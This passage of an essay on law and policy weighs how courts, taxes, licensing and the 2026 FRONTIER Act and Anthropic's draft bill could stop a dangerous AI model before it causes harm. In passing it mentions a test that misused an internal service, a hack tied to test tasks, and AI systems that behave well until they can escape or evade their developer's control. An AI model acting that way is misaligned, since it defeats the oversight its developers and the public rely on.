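| Those earlier payments come from smaller harms, through damages or insurance premiums | They agree |
| The payments may not rise and fall with the risk of extinction | Weil partly agrees, but expects enough overlap to be useful |
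| The law therefore needs a way to restrain developers before anyone suffers harm | Weil would accept some regulation as a supplement, but not as the main protection |

The argument depends mainly on how closely payments for smaller harms correspond to extinction risk. The connection looks weak in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI might have prevented the hack by removing 198 test tasks without making any model safer.

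Weil replies that other policies would fail too. He told Filan that no policy short of a ban would stop a developer from releasing a system that looks safe on all the available evidence and then kills everyone. He is right about this case, but the critics' argument doesn't depend on it. Suppose a developer's own tests suggest a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction, and it goes ahead because it can never lose more than it owns. Unlike a court that could only award damages, somebody with the power to forbid the release could stop it.

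### Asking a court for an injunction

Besides awarding damages, courts can issue injunctions, which order someone to do something or to stop doing it. A judge can fine or jail people who disobey. Courts sometimes grant an injunction before any harm occurs. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order that closed a hazardous-waste site in the village of Wilsonville and made its owner dig up the waste. The site lay partly above an old coal mine, and experts had warned that the ground could sink and release the chemicals. One of the judges, Howard Ryan, added that courts should require a lower probability of harm for an injunction when the harm would be more severe.

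Ryan's rule would suit catastrophic AI risks, but American courts usually require more. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about naval sonar and whales, the US Supreme Court held that anyone seeking an order before trial must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. Read literally, this would protect a developer whose model had a 1% chance of killing everyone, or 80 million expected deaths, because that harm would be unlikely.

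In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that the European laboratory CERN was about to switch on near Geneva. They feared it would create a microscopic black hole that would grow and swallow the Earth. Their case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy*, relied on an American environmental law and on the department's help in paying for the collider. The judge dismissed it that September without deciding whether the collider was dangerous. The law did not apply because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the cost and did not control the project. In 2010 an appeals court added that Wagner lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury.

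A suit against an American AI developer would avoid part of this problem, because the developer controls its own models and an American court can give it orders. A state attorney general can also sue on the public's behalf, as California's has done over the Hugging Face hack. But a private group would still have serious difficulty establishing standing in federal court.

In 2006 a federal appeals court let an environmental group challenge a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Each person's risk of skin cancer from the rule was only about 1 in 200,000, but the group had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them could be expected to get it. The risk of extinction does not add up across members in this way. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the chance that it will kill at least one member is also one in a million, however large the group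 is.

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson asks what a judge should do if a case like Sancho's got past these obstacles. The judge could not check the physics, and most of the qualified experts would have careers or friends that depended on the collider. Weighing harms against benefits wouldn't help much either. If the judge treated the loss of humanity as infinite, even an absurdly small probability would justify an injunction, but ignoring small probabilities would rule out an injunction altogether.

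Johnson suggests that the judge examine how people concluded that the collider was safe. Physicists had first said that colliders lacked the energy to make black holes. When new theories suggested that this one might make them, physicists relied on a prediction that tiny black holes evaporate. A later study added the argument that very dense stars have survived being hit by cosmic rays for billions of years. A judge can ask why the reasons kept changing, who wrote the safety reports, and whether anybody independent looked for mistakes.

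Those questions matter because a safety report can be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about the collider in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but one such report in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and the true risk in those cases averages one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

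Johnson's method might work better for AI than for black holes. A judge doesn't need to understand how a model works to see that OpenAI's staff found a test misusing an internal service in June 2026 and let it continue. However, the method helps a judge decide how far to trust a developer's safety report, but it doesn't measure the risk. It also works only if somebody learns about the project in time. CERN built its collider publicly over many years, while an AI developer can train a model without telling anyone outside the company.

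### A tax on expected harm

A tax on risk would charge the developer for a model's expected harm before training or release, without waiting for an accident or a lawsuit. It would resemble Trout's fee, except that the developer would get no government guarantee in return.

The company in the earlier example has a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With $100 billion to lose, it would expect to pay about $10 billion under Weil's punitive damages, too little to stop it. A tax would charge it the whole expected loss of $80 billion. Since it expects to make only $50 billion, it would drop the project. If the risk were one in 100,000, the tax would be $800 billion, which the company could not pay, so the tax would work as a ban. Such a tax comes close to making developers "as cautious as I would be if I owned the world", which is what Weil told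 Filan he wants.

Weil likes taxes of this kind and used to campaign for one on carbon. He doubts one would work for AI because officials would have nothing comparable to a ton of carbon dioxide to measure. Every ton does about the same damage, whoever emits it, but two models trained with the same computing power can carry very different risks. He would like to tax "misalignment", the failure of a system to do what people want, without taxing safe AI. If officials could measure misalignment before release, he says, they could decide whether to allow the model instead of taxing it. A tax might still be useful, because officials could know a model's risk without knowing what the model was worth.

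A jury awarding Weil's punitive damages would need the same estimate, plus estimates of the ordinary harm and the overlap between precautions. The jury would need these only after an accident, while officials setting a tax would have to assess every large model. Both methods require less knowledge than writing detailed safety rules, because they leave the choice of precautions to the developer.

Mistakes in setting a tax would be expensive. If officials put the risk of extinction at one in a billion, the tax would be $80 million, which a large developer would hardly notice. If they put it at one in 100,000, nobody could afford to build the model. Experts' estimates of the risk differ by more than this. A developer would at least know the amount of the tax before it started, whereas a developer facing punitive damages has to guess what a future jury will decide.

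### Suing over exposure to danger

Another way to charge for risk would be to let people sue a developer for endangering them, even if nothing went wrong. Each person's share of a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would be worth only $10, too little for anyone to hire a lawyer, but eight billion people suing together would be owed the full $80 billion. If only the 340 million or so people in the United States could claim, the developer would pay about $3.4 billion, or 4% of the expected harm.

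American courts are reluctant to award damages for risk alone. In 1987 the New Jersey Supreme Court let people who had drunk contaminated well water recover the cost of regular medical checks, but nothing for their higher risk of cancer, because they could not say how much higher it was. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned a credit agency that had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible terrorists. The US Supreme Court held that people whose files had never left the agency could not get damages in federal court, because the risk that their files might be sent out was not enough. State courts can set their own rules on standing, but they would still need a way to estimate the risk.

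| Method | Who estimates the risk | When |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on risk | Officials | Before training or release |
| Claim for exposure | A jury | At any time after the developer creates the danger |
| Weil's punitive damages | A jury | After a smaller accident |
| Injunction | A judge | When someone learns of the danger and sues |
| Prior approval | Officials | Before training or release |

### The case for prior approval

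Prior approval produces a different result from an injunction when the evidence is poor. Suppose nobody can say whether a new model's chance of causing a catastrophe is one in a hundred or one in a billion. A judge would probably refuse an injunction because the person asking for it had not shown that harm was likely, so the developer could release the model. A licensing official could refuse a licence until the developer showed that the model was safe enough.

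Waiting is often better when only one of the possible mistakes is permanent. An official who wrongly refuses a model can approve it the next year, but nobody can reverse human extinction or recall every copy of a model once its weights are public.

Thalidomide shows how prior approval can work. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer of new medicines at the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve the drug, a sedative already on sale in Europe, because the evidence of its safety was too weak. Doctors later discovered that it caused severe birth defects, which affected roughly 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States. Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she first refused, but she only had to find that the company had not shown the drug to be safe.

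Ramakrishnan concludes that regulation before harm is "urgently required" and that liability alone would be inadequate and in some respects perverse, because it discourages developers from looking for dangers. This is a strong argument for compulsory outside investigation, but investigators don't necessarily need the power to approve each model.

### The case against it

Weil's main objection is that officials know too little to write rules that reliably make AI safe. Kelsey's example is a partial answer, because an official can demand evidence without knowing how to solve the problem. But people in her field knew roughly what good evidence looked like. Nobody has an equivalent test for a system that might behave well until it is strong enough to escape. Without one, an official might refuse every model or accept whatever proof the developer offered.

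An agency that lacks expertise may also come to depend on the companies it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A jury has less opportunity to form ties with a developer because it hears only one case.

Prior approval can protect established companies from competition. Between 1950 and 1974, the American agency that licensed airlines received 79 applications from companies wanting to start scheduled domestic services, and granted none. OpenAI or Anthropic could cover the cost of years of paperwork, while a new rival could not. A law could reduce this problem by covering only the most dangerous models, which few new companies could afford to build anyway.

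Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents. Suppose a six-month review of a model costs the public $50 billion in lost benefits and halves the risk of extinction. If the original risk was one in a million, the review prevents $40 billion of expected harm and isn't worth its cost. If the risk was one in 100,000, the review prevents $400 billion of expected harm and is clearly worth it. Foreign developers might not wait, though, and Weil expects a worldwide ban to be extraordinarily hard to enforce. He thinks liability would be easier to spread, but it too would miss developers in countries that refused to adopt it.

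Weil told Filan that a regulator could require enough insurance to cover the worst harm a model could do, instead of granting or refusing a licence. But no insurer could cover the most dangerous models. The regulator would have to either accept too little cover, leaving the largest risks uncharged, or demand full cover, which would amount to refusing the licence.

### How the FRONTIER Act would stop a model

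Two American proposals from 2026 would let the government stop a dangerous model without making developers seek permission first.

| | Licensing | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the government does nothing | The model waits | The model goes ahead | The model goes ahead |
| Who can stop the model | The licensing agency | The commerce secretary | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
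| Who has to prove something | The developer | The secretary | The Commerce Department |
| When a court first considers the decision | After a refusal, if the developer appeals | Usually after a final order | Before the model stops |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. These developers would have to hire a licensed IVO, which would report on them at least every six months. The IVO would judge whether their precautions were good enough for each model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks.

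That is close to the question a licensing agency would ask, but a bad answer would not by itself stop the model. If an IVO found a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that a model would help somebody kill ten million people, it would recommend improvements, and the developer would have to explain how it would respond. The secretary could suspend the model only if the catastrophic risk was "imminent", which the bill defines as present or impending. A lawyer for the developer would argue that a 1-in-1,000 annual risk is neither present nor impending. Fathom (2026) supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix such problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

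If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then issue a provisional order suspending the model's development, release or internal use. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and last at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, after which the secretary could renew it on a new finding.

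The bill would remove some of the obstacles that defeated Sancho and Wagner. Nobody would need standing to ask the secretary for an order. If a developer disobeyed the order, the attorney general could get an injunction without proving irreparable harm. A court reviewing a final order would decide only whether it was lawful and reasonable.

The same provisions give one official a great deal of power. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. A secretary could therefore stop a model for 45 days and let the order lapse, and the developer might never get a ruling on whether the order was justified. The developer could ask for a hearing, but the secretary would hold it. A secretary captured by the industry could also choose not to act, because nothing in the emergency power would require action.

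Developers would remain open to most lawsuits. The bill would bar some state safety rules, but it preserves "generally applicable laws", which probably include negligence law. It would protect the IVOs from almost all claims over a catastrophe, unless someone could prove wilful misconduct. An IVO that missed a serious danger might lose its licence, but it would rarely have to pay the victims. Weil's criticism of certifiers who lose nothing when they are wrong therefore still applies, though the risk of losing the licence should give IVOs some reason to be careful.

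### Anthropic's draft and the chances of either becoming law

Anthropic has privately shown lawmakers a draft bill that relies more on the courts. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which cites a Politico report of 16 October, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. It could do so only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

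This is essentially an injunction with a government plaintiff, which would solve the problem of standing. Because outside evaluators would have to report imminent risks within 72 hours, it would also partly solve the problem of finding out in time. But a judge would still have to choose between experts before any harm occurred, which is the problem that troubled Johnson. Much would also depend on how probable the harm had to be. A judge who followed *Winter* and required that harm be likely would refuse to stop a model with a 1% chance of starting a pandemic.

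Having a judge decide first offers some protection against political misuse. Anthropic may want that protection partly because, as CNA reports, the federal government made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The extra step need not be slow, since judges can act within hours in an emergency. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

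Neither proposal is close to becoming law. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described Anthropic's text as an early, private draft. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to committee the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would keep state laws that are stricter than the federal one. The current Congress ends in early January, so the bill's sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

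In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced versions of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill much closer to licensing. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had enough staff and had set safety rules. The Trump administration, by contrast, has issued an executive order that rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models.
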